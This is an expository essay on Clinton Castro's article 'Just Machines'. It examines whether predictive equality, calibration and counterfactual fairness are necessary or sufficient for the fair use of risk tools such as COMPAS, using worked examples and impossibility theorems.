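# Clinton Castro's "Just Machines" on fairness criteria for predictive algorithms

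## The COMPAS dispute and why two measures of fairness conflict

*Just Machines* is a 2022 article by the philosopher Clinton Castro on what makes it fair to base decisions about people on data-driven predictions. Castro teaches at the Information School of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and works on data ethics and epistemology. The article appeared in *Public Affairs Quarterly* (volume 36, number 2, pages 163–183). All quotations and figures are from the preprint Castro posted on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers.

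Lenders have long used credit scores to predict how likely a person is to repay a debt. Cheap data and computing power have since spread this kind of scoring to many other decisions, including some in the criminal courts. Researchers in the field of fair machine learning have proposed a number of statistical measures for detecting bias in such systems, and Castro asks whether the popular ones work. He uses "fair" to mean, roughly, not wrongfully biased against members of protected classes, such as people of a particular race or sex, though he grants that the word usually covers more.

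Castro argues that none of three proposed measures is necessary or sufficient for a system to be fair to use. Predictive equality requires that the system raise false alarms equally often in each group. Calibration requires that a given score mean the same thing whatever group a person belongs to. Counterfactual fairness, a newer measure, requires that a decision about a person be the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In his view, all three fail because they track only whether a rule is applied equally and impartially, whatever the rule says.

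The first two measures became famous as competing standards in a dispute over software that scores criminal defendants. Understanding the dispute requires knowing roughly how such software calculates a score.

### From past data to a risk score

Castro's introductory example is about telling dog breeds apart. Someone who cannot tell Boston Terriers from French Bulldogs goes to a dog park with an expert and writes down each dog's height, weight and breed. Height and weight are the features, breed is the target variable, and the notes are the training data. Plotted on a chart, the two breeds form fairly distinct clusters. One vertical and one horizontal line divide the chart into quadrants, and the classification rule labels dogs in the short, heavy quadrant French Bulldogs and all others Boston Terriers. On Castro's made-up data, the rule classifies all 23 Boston Terriers correctly but mistakes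 5 of the 18 French Bulldogs for Boston Terriers. A computer does the same thing with many more features, using curved boundaries in more dimensions than anyone can draw.

A risk tool uses people's features to predict an outcome. The features might be age and number of earlier arrests, and the outcome a new arrest within two years. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) models the tool as sorting people into bins by their features and giving each bin a risk score, which serves as the probability of the outcome for everyone in it. A threshold then turns the score into a label such as "high risk".

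Castro describes how unfairness can enter at each stage without anyone intending it. In choosing features, for example, a school district that wants to hire effective teachers might measure its past hires by how much their pupils' test scores rose, notice that the best performers came from certain colleges, and decide to interview only graduates of those colleges. But suppose that minority teachers tend to work in schools with more minority pupils, that those schools get less money, and that poor funding makes test scores hard to raise. Suppose also that the favoured colleges are not diverse. The pattern in the data is real, but a hiring rule based on it shuts out minority teachers for reasons unrelated to how well they teach.

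The data can also be flawed. A court may want to release only those defendants who will not reoffend, but it has records of arrests rather than offences. Castro points out that in the United States black and white people commit many types of crime at similar rates, while police arrest black people for them much more often. A tool trained on arrest records reproduces that difference as a difference in predicted risk.

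The threshold is the last entry point, and it depends more on values than on data. Lowering it keeps more harmless people in jail, while raising it frees more people who will offend. Choosing a threshold therefore requires deciding how many errors of one kind are worth one error of the other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm, a range wide enough to support very different thresholds. The choice also determines how many innocent black defendants and how many innocent white defendants stay in jail. As Castro says, none of this is peculiar to machine learning. A clerk doing the statistics by hand could make the same mistakes, though more slowly and with fewer people affected.

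### The dispute of 2016

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk tool that Northpointe developed. It uses answers to a questionnaire to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending, and officials consult the scores when deciding on bail, sentencing and parole. It does not use race as an input. In 2026, California's corrections department still assigns COMPAS scores to prisoners, according to KQED's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*.

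In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) that called the COMPAS software biased against black people. The reporters obtained the scores of people booked in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. They describe their method in a technical companion to the story, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, and treated any score above "low" (5 or more) as a prediction of recidivism.

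Of the defendants who were not arrested again, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) had received such a score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). COMPAS made the opposite error more often for white defendants, rating 48% of those who were arrested again as low risk, compared with 28% of the black defendants who were. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the gap in false alarms widened to about three to one.

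Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. It argued that a judge who reads "high risk" on a form needs to know how likely such a person is to reoffend. Northpointe said this likelihood was about the same for black and white defendants, and ProPublica's own tables support that fairly well. Of the defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants were arrested again.

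Both sides had their basic facts right, though ProPublica's data contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced it to the reporters' two-year sample, which kept some repeat offenders it should have excluded. Correcting the error lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so ProPublica's complaint against COMPAS still holds. The predictive values, on which Northpointe relied, change more.

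### The two measures defined

ProPublica's complaint, in Castro's terms, is that COMPAS violates predictive equality. The measure belongs to a family called classification parity, whose members all require equal predictive performance across groups and differ in which aspect of performance they compare. Predictive equality compares false positive rates. Let FP be the number of people wrongly predicted to have the outcome, and TN the number correctly predicted not to have it. The false positive rate is then

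FP / (FP + TN).

The denominator of the false positive rate is everyone who did not have the outcome, whatever the prediction was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly gives it as everyone *predicted* to have the trait, which yields the chance that a "high risk" label is mistaken. Under that definition, ProPublica would have had almost no case, because, as Northpointe pointed out, a "high risk" label was mistaken about as often for black defendants as for white defendants.

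Calibration requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. Castro states this as independence, meaning that once we know the score, learning a person's race should not change our estimate of the chance of rearrest. A practical argument for calibration is that if "high risk" meant a 60% chance of rearrest for one group and 40% for another, a judge who wanted to be accurate would have a reason to look at the defendant's race before deciding how seriously to take the label. A tool may be calibrated for one pair of groups but not for another. ProPublica estimated that 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 48% of the women.

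Castro credits Northpointe with showing that COMPAS is calibrated, but Chouldechova attributes the score-by-score test of calibration to a separate reply by Flores and colleagues. She says Northpointe tested predictive parity, which requires that the same share of people above the threshold reoffend in each group. A calibrated tool with many scores can fail this test, because one group's members may cluster just over the threshold and the other's far above it. If the tool has only two labels, calibration guarantees predictive parity.

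### ASTROLABE

To show how the measures conflict, Castro invents a tool called ASTROLABE, which labels defendants low or high risk before trial. Its results follow the COMPAS pattern in round numbers.

| Group and label | Defendants | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Share rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low risk | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Black, high risk | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| **All black defendants** | 300 | 180 | 120 | 60% |
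| White, low risk | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| White, high risk | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| **All white defendants** | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% |

ASTROLABE is perfectly calibrated because, for both groups, a low-risk label means a 20% chance of rearrest and a high-risk label means an 80% chance. But the base rates of rearrest differ, at 60% for black defendants and 40% for white defendants, and so do the false positive rates. ASTROLABE labelled 40 of the 120 black defendants who were not rearrested as high risk, a rate of 1/3, compared with 10 of the 90 white defendants who were not rearrested, a rate of 1/9.

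In the preprint, Castro mistakenly writes that black defendants who are not rearrested are "twice as likely" as their white counterparts to get the wrong label, and gives the figures as 2/15 and 1/15. Those fractions (40/300 and 10/150) are the false positives as a share of *all* defendants in each group, including those who were rearrested. Among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants are three times as likely as white defendants to get the wrong label. The error doesn't affect the argument, since the rates are unequal either way, but it understates the gap that remains despite calibration.

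The rates are reversed for errors in the other direction. ASTROLABE labels as low risk 20 of the 180 black defendants who are arrested again (1/9) and 20 of the 60 white defendants who are (1/3). So the tool is more often too harsh on black defendants and more often too lenient on white defendants, even though its labels mean the same thing for both groups.

### Why the gap is forced

One might hope that a better design would close the gap. A little algebra shows why it would not. Call a group's base rate p. Let v be the share of people labelled high who are rearrested, and f the share of people labelled low who are, with v larger than f. Calibration means that v and f are the same for both groups. If h is the share of a group that gets the high label, the rearrests in the two bins have to add up to the base rate:

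p = v·h + f·(1 − h), so h = (p − f) / (v − f).

The base rate therefore settles how many people get the high label. A fraction 1 − v of them are false positives, and dividing by the share of the group with no new arrest, 1 − p, gives

false positive rate = (1 − v)(p − f) / ((v − f)(1 − p)).

Setting v = 0.8 and f = 0.2 gives a false positive rate of 1/3 for p = 0.6 and 1/9 for p = 0.4, as in the table. As p rises, the top of the fraction grows and the bottom shrinks, so the group with the higher rearrest rate always has the higher false positive rate. A higher base rate puts more people in the high bin, each with the same one-in-five chance of being there by mistake, so there are more false positives. It also leaves fewer people without a new arrest, so those false positives make up a larger share of that group. The two groups' false positive rates are equal only when v = 1, because everyone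 labelled high is then rearrested and neither group has any false positives.

Chouldechova proves a related result from a weaker assumption. She holds only v equal across groups (predictive parity) and leaves f free. Writing FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, she shows that

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR).

If v is the same for two groups and p differs, then FPR and FNR cannot both be equal, so long as the tool makes some false positives. One of them still can be. Suppose ASTROLABE's designers wanted a false positive rate of 1/9 for black defendants too, and kept v at 80%. By Chouldechova's formula, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the black defendants who are later rearrested. Roughly 54% of black defendants labelled low risk would then be rearrested, against 20% of white ones, so the tool would no longer be calibrated.

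Chouldechova puts the recidivism rates in Broward County at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so by the theorem, a tool that satisfies predictive parity there must have unequal error rates of some kind. She also finds that a large imbalance remains at the higher threshold preferred by some critics, who had objected that ProPublica's was too low.

Kleinberg and colleagues cover tools with any number of scores, where the two-label formula no longer applies. They compare average scores instead of error rates at a threshold. Their first condition is a strict form of calibration. Of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% must have the outcome. The second condition is that people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same holds for people with the outcome. They prove that a tool can meet all three conditions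 only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Similarly, a tool can almost meet them only if its predictions are almost perfect or the base rates are almost equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives a short explanation of why calibration conflicts with equal error rates. It defines a group's false positive rate as the average score of people without the outcome, and its false negative rate as the average shortfall from 1 among people with the outcome. In a calibrated tool, the false negative rate is always (1 − p)/p times the false positive rate, where p is the group's base rate. A plot of one rate against the other is therefore a straight line through the origin whose slope depends only on p. Groups with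 different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin, so a calibrated tool can have the same two error rates for both groups only if both rates are zero.

Two such lines still have points at the same height, or at the same distance along, so calibration can coexist with *one* equal error rate. Pleiss and colleagues show that if the predictions for the worse-served group can't be improved, achieving this requires making them worse for the other group. The best available method is to pick some of that group's members at random, discard the tool's information about them, and give them their group's average as a score. This preserves calibration, but the people picked lose an informative score by chance, which Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to find objectionable in a court or a hospital.

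If ASTROLABE's labels are read as probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, black defendants with no new arrest have an average score of 0.4, and white ones about 0.27. Bringing the white average up to 0.4 would mean discarding the information on every white defendant and scoring them all at 0.4, so a court could no longer use the tool to decide which of them to release. It would also widen the gap in false negatives. Equalizing the false negatives instead would put every black defendant at 0.6. With other numbers, the method might discard information on only part of the group, or there might be no solution at all. Pleiss and colleagues advise that in practice it may be better to choose calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a relaxed version of both.

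## Are equal false positive rates or calibration required for fairness?

An imperfect tool usually cannot have both equal false positive rates and calibration, so it matters whether fairness requires either of them. Castro argues that it requires neither, using invented cases to test each measure. Necessary and sufficient conditions allow no exceptions, so one convincing case of a fair system that fails a measure is enough to show that the measure is not necessary for fairness, and one of an unfair system that satisfies it is enough to show that it is not sufficient.

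Castro considers such cases only under what he calls "normal operating conditions", because they would otherwise be too easy to find. A judge could, for example, use a good risk score to jail people out of spite. Under normal operating conditions, someone bases a life-affecting decision on the prediction, and the prediction is, at least at first sight, a reasonable basis for it. The system works properly and is used as intended. Its makers were minimally competent, so that its predictions are reliable, and had no malice or discriminatory intent. Castro has no definition of fairness precise enough to decide the cases, so his argument depends on readers sharing his intuitions about them.

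### Predictive equality

In Castro's case Violent Offense, a court has a limited number of vouchers for free anger-management counselling. To protect the public, it wants to give them to defendants at high risk of committing a violent offence while on bail. Men commit such offences much more often than women. The court's tool is calibrated and accurate but not perfect, so its false positive rate is higher for men. If it performed like ASTROLABE, with men in place of black defendants and women in place of white ones, it would flag one in three men who would not offend and one in nine women who would not offend. Castro sees nothing unfair in this, since a man who does not need counselling can decline it. He concludes that predictive equality is not necessary for fairness.

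In Violent Offense Two, a court decides whom to refuse bail. The designers of its risk tool value predictive equality, so they lower the bar for labelling women high risk until women's false positive rate matches men's. Castro calls the result "deeply unfair" because some women bear a burden to make up for the bad behaviour of men. He gives no numbers, but we can reuse ASTROLABE's. The original tool wrongly flags 10 of the 90 women who would not offend, and matching the men's rate of one in three means flagging 30. If the court picks the extra women at random from those labelled low risk, it has to jail 25 more women, 20 of whom would not have offended, while men with the same 20% risk go home.

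One could object that the case breaks Castro's own conditions because setting separate bars for men and women is discriminatory. But Long (2020) points out in *Fairness in machine learning* that if scores are calibrated and base rates differ, equalizing false positive rates requires a lower bar for the group with the lower base rate. Ruling out all systems with separate bars as discriminatory would therefore leave little reason to accept predictive equality.

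One weakness of Violent Offense is that being flagged brings a benefit, a counselling voucher. A defender of predictive equality could say that it is required only when a flag brings a burden, such as jail, and Castro's case would not count against this narrower claim. The case is also less clear when we consider false negatives. On ASTROLABE's figures, one in three of the women who would go on to offend would get no voucher, compared with one in nine of the men. If the counselling helps, these women may have a complaint. Violent Offense is therefore weaker evidence against equalized odds, which requires equal rates of both kinds of error, than against predictive equality.

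Long, who wrote before *Just Machines* and whom Castro does not cite, describes a similar case in which a government gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalizing false positive rates would then mean setting a higher bar for black defendants and giving money to fewer of them. But in another of Long's cases, the flag is a B grade, which is unwelcome. An instructor grades papers from two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in Section 2 the numbers are reversed. The instructor gives 10 Bs in Section 1, 2 of them to papers that deserved an A, and 20 Bs in Section 2, 4 of them to papers that deserved an A. A fifth of the Bs in each section are therefore mistaken, but 10% of the students who deserved an A in Section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in Section 2.

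Filbert, one of the four students wrongly given a B in Section 2, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the instructor would have graded his paper the same way there. If the instructor had been slightly harsher on Section 1 and given 12 Bs, 3 of them mistaken, a B would have been less reliable there than in Section 2. Filbert should then prefer Section 2, even though its false positive rate would still be much higher (40% against 15%). Long concludes that a higher false positive rate does not by itself give members of a group a complaint of unfairness.

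*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021), which Castro cites, goes further with an example in which even the base rates are equal. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. Yet because Room B has more coins that are hard to predict, the false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%.

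No algorithm could predict the coins better, and this one ignores which room a person is in. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates do not make an algorithm unfair. He finds the same for eight other statistical measures, so calibration is the only one he considers that could still be required for fairness. He adds that one could attach payoffs to the predictions without making anything unfair, which helps answer the objection that flags matter only when they burden people.

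Filbert's section did not affect what he wrote, and the rooms did not affect the coins. In the courts, however, a person's race can affect the evidence, for instance by leading police to stop him more often, which lengthens his arrest record. A black defendant with such a record may have good reason to wish he had been in the other group. Hedden grants that his rooms differ from races in this respect, but says that a single fair case is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. He is right, but this leaves open whether equal error rates matter when group membership affects the evidence.

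### Grant's revision and Castro's earlier paper

David Gray Grant, in a 2023 *Synthese* article that PhilArchive lists as citing "Just Machines", argues that a fair decision procedure must satisfy equalized odds, but he defines equalized odds differently. The usual version classifies people by what happens later, so a defendant who is not rearrested counts as someone the tool should not have flagged, even if he was very likely to be rearrested. Grant instead classifies people by facts already settled when the decision is made, such as how strongly a defendant is disposed to reoffend. A prediction that was right about those facts is then not an error, even if the defendant is never rearrested.

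This answers Hedden's example. Someone with a 0.75 coin is more likely to get heads, so the algorithm classifies him correctly even if his coin lands tails, and it makes no errors of Grant's kind in either room. However, nobody can determine a defendant's disposition from the recorded outcome. ProPublica could count rearrests, but no similar count would show whether COMPAS satisfies the revised measure, and Grant accepts that we cannot always tell whether a procedure is fair. The revised measure also still conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. Violent Offense remains a problem too, since a tool for handing out vouchers might misjudge men's dispositions more often, and this would seem no more unfair than before.

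Grant leaves open *why* fairness requires equalized odds. He refers readers to Castro's earlier paper "What's Wrong with Machine Bias" (*Ergo*, 2019) for one possible answer, limited to predicting recidivism. The puzzle in that paper is that the judgments of risk tools reproduce past discrimination but are well supported by evidence. Castro wants to explain what is wrong with these judgments without condemning every statistical inference about people.

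Purves and Davis, in *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, cite Castro's 2019 paper for the view that unequal error rates, but not miscalibration, are *evidence* of unfairness. That view is consistent with *Just Machines*, where Castro still allows that unequal false positive rates can be a warning sign, though they would be a misleading one in Violent Offense. But Grant needs the stronger claim that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, which Castro rejects in 2022, at least as a general rule. He could perhaps still accept it for jail decisions, but the preprint of *Just Machines* does not cite the earlier paper or say whether he does.

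### Calibration and biased policing

To show that calibration is not sufficient for fairness, Castro returns to ASTROLABE and supposes that biased policing has distorted its arrest data, so that it overpredicts reoffending by black defendants. ASTROLABE still passes the test for calibration, because the test compares its labels with the same distorted arrest data. Castro regards this as a paragon of unfairness.

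Castro imagines a second tool, SEXTANT, to show that calibration is not necessary for fairness. SEXTANT adjusts ASTROLABE's labels for biased policing so that they match actual reoffending more closely. Black defendants whom SEXTANT labels low risk are rearrested more often than white defendants with the same label, so it violates calibration. Castro thinks we would be reluctant to call it unfair for that reason.

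Castro gives no figures for SEXTANT, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose it moves 50 black defendants from ASTROLABE's high-risk group to the low-risk group, and that 40 of them are rearrested, matching the 80% rate for the high-risk label. Suppose also that 30 of the rearrests in the enlarged low-risk group happen only because police watch black neighbourhoods more closely.

| Black defendants labelled low risk | Number | Rearrested | Share |
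|---|---|---|---|
| By ASTROLABE | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| By SEXTANT | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| By SEXTANT, without the 30 extra rearrests | 150 | 30 | 20% |

The rate for white defendants labelled low risk is 20%. By ordinary arrest records, then, SEXTANT's low-risk label means something twice as bad for black defendants. On a common yardstick, counting only the arrests that would have happened under equal policing, it means the same for both groups. (For the high-risk label to match too, none of the 120 rearrests among the 150 black defendants still labelled high risk could be due to heavier policing. A realistic correction would have to change more labels.)

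The last row of the table suggests an objection. SEXTANT seems fair and ASTROLABE unfair because only SEXTANT is calibrated, or close to it, to actual reoffending, which is what the court cares about. Castro's cases therefore count against calibration to rearrest, but not against calibration to actual reoffending. Long had already made this distinction about COMPAS in 2020. He argues that if judges take its scores to measure the risk of reoffending, biased policing probably makes the scores miscalibrated, and someone should correct them. He and Castro would agree that SEXTANT is fairer, but Long would attribute the difference to calibration.

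Castro partly anticipates the objection when he says that ASTROLABE satisfies calibration "as it is commonly measured, which is with rates of rearrest". This is a good answer as a criticism of practice, since Northpointe defended COMPAS with arrest data and nobody has a complete record of crimes that police never detected. Checking SEXTANT's calibration to reoffending would require an estimate of how biased the police are, which the parties to a dispute could contest. But the answer does not show that calibration is the wrong standard. Castro's own definition mentions rearrest only as an example of an outcome, so a defender of calibration can blame the choice of outcome. Castro needs a case with accurate data to refute calibration as a principle.

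### Calibration with accurate data

Counterexamples to the claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness are fairly easy to find. Long, who defends calibration, agrees that it is not enough, because a court can choose the wrong threshold for detention or use a needlessly inaccurate tool. A tool could even ignore everything except race and give all of ASTROLABE's black defendants a score of 60% and all the white ones 40%. Each score would match the group's true rate, but a court that detained everyone above 50% would jail all the black defendants and release all the white ones. This tool would hardly meet Castro's normal operating conditions, but it shows how little calibration rules out.

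Necessity is harder to refute. Long's argument for it begins with how a court should choose its bar. Let *a* be how much worse it is to detain a harmless person than to release him, and *b* how much worse it is to release someone who will reoffend than to detain him. If the court wants to do the least harm on average, it should detain people whose chance of reoffending is above

a / (a + b).

If *a* is three times *b*, for instance, the bar is 75%. Suppose that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants, and a judge who does not know this detains everyone with an 8. The black defendants then have a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for the white defendants. The judge is in effect using a lower bar for black defendants, as if mistakes about them mattered less. Long allows separate bars if detention does more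 harm to one group, but miscalibration would produce the right bars only by luck.

Hedden keeps calibration because he thinks a score should be equally good evidence about everyone who receives it. Lily Hu (2025), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that calibration does not ensure this. COMPAS, for example, is not calibrated between men and women, and only a perfectly accurate tool is calibrated for every group to which people belong. So a calibrated score can mean different things for people in different groups. Calibration between races may still have a point, but anyone who requires calibration for some groups and not others needs a reason other than that the score should mean the same for everyone.

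Hedden's example also supports calibration less than it may seem to. His scores are calibrated, but a prediction of heads is correct for 75% of the people who receive it in Room A and only 60% in Room B. Castro's definition of calibration covers labels such as "high risk" as well as numerical scores, so the label "heads" violates calibration in a case that Hedden considers perfectly fair.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) provides the hiring case that Castro needs in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, and gives its figures in a parallel book chapter, *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. Because of past sexism, far fewer women than men have the experience a job requires. A hiring committee correctly classifies 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones, whatever their sex. Changing the name on an application from a man's to a woman's would make no difference.

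| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who are | 84% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |

The committee's verdicts are badly miscalibrated, since most of the men it calls qualified are qualified but most of the women it calls qualified are not. Yet researchers who test employers for bias by sending out matched applications would find none here, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree. To calibrate its verdicts, the committee would have to hold women to a higher standard than men with the same record. Hedden seems committed to accepting this. He considers a version of his example with unlabelled coins, in which only a person's room indicates the chance of heads, and says he would rather use the room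 than give up calibration.

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we cannot hold all three of these claims together: that miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, that it is unfair in sentencing, and that the same standard applies to both. He is confident of the third. He is less sure which of the other two to give up, but leans towards allowing some miscalibration in sentencing when base rates differ. He does not say that equal error rates are the right standard, and he accepts that miscalibration with another cause, such as a stereotype of minority men as dangerous, may well be unfair. PhilArchive's list of works citing *Just Machines* includes neither him nor Hu, but his hiring example supports Castro's conclusion better than SEXTANT does, because the employer cares about qualification itself and no biased record is used as a proxy for it.

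His committee, like Long's instructor, would treat the same paper or application the same way whichever group it came from. The instructor's grades are calibrated but have unequal error rates, while the committee's verdicts have equal error rates but are miscalibrated. If neither is unfair, fairness requires neither calibration nor equal error rates.

Long could reply that hiring is a poor guide to jail, where a miscalibrated score exposes people to a serious harm. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on who relies on the score and how it affects them. In their first example, Ann and Bob choose films using scores that they treat as their chances of liking each film. A film they like is worth 1, one they dislike is worth -1, and staying home is worth 0, so a film is worth watching if the chance of liking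 it is above 50%. The scores are accurate for women but misleading for men, so Bob watches bad films and skips good ones, and men in general do worse than women. Equal error rates would not prevent this. If the men's bad recommendations are mostly films they have a 10% chance of liking, and the women's are films they have a 40% chance of liking, each mistake leaves a man 0.8 worse off on average than staying home, and a woman 0.2 worse off.

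In the second example, a judge uses different thresholds for men and women so that the error rates are equal. The labels are miscalibrated, but Loi and Heitz argue that this does not discriminate, because men and women who would not reoffend face the same risk of staying in prison. Their conclusion depends on comparing only those people. Averaged over all men and all women, the expected harm is greater for women, since more of them would not reoffend and could be held by mistake.

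## Is it enough that a decision would be the same for someone of another race or sex?

Predictive equality and calibration compare statistics for whole groups. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), concerns individuals and what causes the predictions about them. Castro tests this measure as he tested the other two, with a fair system that fails it and an unfair one that satisfies it.

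### The law-school model

To say what would have happened to someone of another race, we need a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each one that gives its value from the variables that influence it. Castro adapts an example from Kusner and colleagues in which a law school uses applicants' college grades and scores on the LSAT, the admission test, to predict how well they will do in their first year. In the model, race and sex affect grades, test scores and first-year success through racism and sexism. Knowledge of the law also affects all three, but race and sex do not affect knowledge, an assumption Castro calls improbable.

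In Castro's made-up case, Hanlon, a white man with an A− average and an LSAT score of 130, gets in. To check whether his race and sex made the difference, we first infer his knowledge of the law from everything else we know about him. Suppose it is medium. We then change his race to Black and his sex to female, keep knowledge at medium, and use the equations to calculate the grades and score this person would have. She would have a B+ average and a 140, and the system rejects her despite her higher test score. Because Hanlon and this counterpart get different decisions, the system is not counterfactually fair.

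In symbols, let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded features, U the background variables (such as knowledge) and Ŷ the prediction. For a person with A = a and X = x, the measure requires that

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′. The subscript A←a′ means that we set the attribute to a′ and recalculate everything that depends on it. The formula uses probabilities because a person's recorded features may not settle the background variables exactly.

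Counterfactual fairness is a different test from changing the name on an application. Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee passes the name-change test but fails counterfactual fairness, because some of the women it rejected would have had the required experience if they had been men.

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on records of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They inferred each student's "knowledge" and predicted first-year grades from that alone. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex. The loss of accuracy is small, but the fairness of the result depends on the causal model being right, and data can't fully establish that. Silva, one of the four people who devised the measure, gives an example in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024)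 of two causal models that no experiment could tell apart but that differ in which predictions are counterfactually fair.

### Which inputs does the measure allow?

Castro says that a decision is counterfactually fair if and only if protected attributes affect none of the variables the system uses. Kusner and colleagues prove only that this condition is sufficient. They add, with an example, that a decision can sometimes be counterfactually fair even if the system uses a variable that race affects, provided that race has no overall influence on the prediction.

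A car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive. Let A stand for race, U for aggressiveness, X for the preference for red and Y for accidents, with

X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

An insurer that predicts accidents from colour alone will overcharge members of that race. If it fits a linear prediction to colour and race together, it gets

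Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU.

Race now cancels out. With all three coefficients set to 1, a driver with A = 1 and U = 2 has X = 3, and the prediction is 3 − 1 = 2. If A had been 0, X would have been 2 and the prediction would still have been 2. This insurer satisfies the measure while using both race and a feature that race affects, so the "only if" in Castro's statement is false. A law school, too, cannot observe knowledge of the law directly and has to infer it from grades and scores that race affects.

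The mistake makes the measure look more like a ban on certain inputs than it is, but it does not harm Castro's argument. He compares an applicant with a counterpart to show that his first case fails the measure, without relying on the general rule. His second case needs only the "if" half of that rule.

### Internship

In Castro's example Internship, a position requires fluent Spanish, and applicants take a test that they pass if and only if they are fluent. Castro stipulates that Spanish is a legitimate requirement and that all the applicants could have become fluent by studying it. One applicant, who is not Hispanic, did not study Spanish and fails. Had he been Hispanic, he would have passed without studying it. The test therefore violates counterfactual fairness, but Castro considers it fair, so counterfactual fairness is not necessary for fairness.

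Even with the equal opportunity to study Spanish that Castro stipulates, applicants from families that didn't speak it might complain that they had to spend years learning what others picked up at home. But one could say the same of most skills, and the employer needs a Spanish speaker. The test seems fair in Castro's narrow sense, which is about wrongful bias against protected groups. If only some schools taught Spanish, and few non-Hispanic pupils could attend them, it would be much less clear that the test was fair.

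A defender of the measure could revise it instead. Kusner and colleagues describe a version that disregards some of the paths by which a protected attribute affects a decision. They illustrate it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women were admitted at a lower rate than men because they tended to apply for more competitive courses. They consider this acceptable if the choice of course was the applicant's own. That reason does not apply to Internship, since nobody chooses the language of their childhood home, but a defender could still allow ethnicity to affect the decision through fluency because the job requires fluency.

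The revised measure then gives the right answer, but only because someone has already decided which influences are fair. Silva accepts that such value judgments have to come from outside the method. Castro does not discuss the revised versions, and Internship refutes only the original.

### Sundial

Castro argues that counterfactual fairness is not enough to make an algorithm fair, using a hypothetical risk tool called SUNDIAL. It labels defendants high risk if they are mischievous and have law knowledge. He stipulates that no protected attribute affects either trait, so SUNDIAL is counterfactually fair. But the police watch some schools and not others, so SUNDIAL assesses many Black people with law knowledge and no white people who have it. It therefore flags only Black defendants, including innocent ones.

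Castro infers from the absence of white defendants with law knowledge that "no innocent white defendants face SUNDIAL". This does not follow, since a white defendant who knows no law may well be innocent. The case works better without the inference, because SUNDIAL flags only people with law knowledge and so flags no white defendants. If some of them are innocent, their false positive rate is zero and the rate for Black defendants is higher, whereas if none were innocent there would be no white rate to compare. A more serious problem is that SUNDIAL misses every white defendant who will reoffend. Castro's normal operating conditions require reliable predictions, so we have to suppose that there are few such defendants.

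The case also requires that a counterfactually fair tool can flag one group more than another. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, which means it gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group. If that were always true, SUNDIAL would be impossible. Silva replies that the claim holds only under particular causal assumptions.

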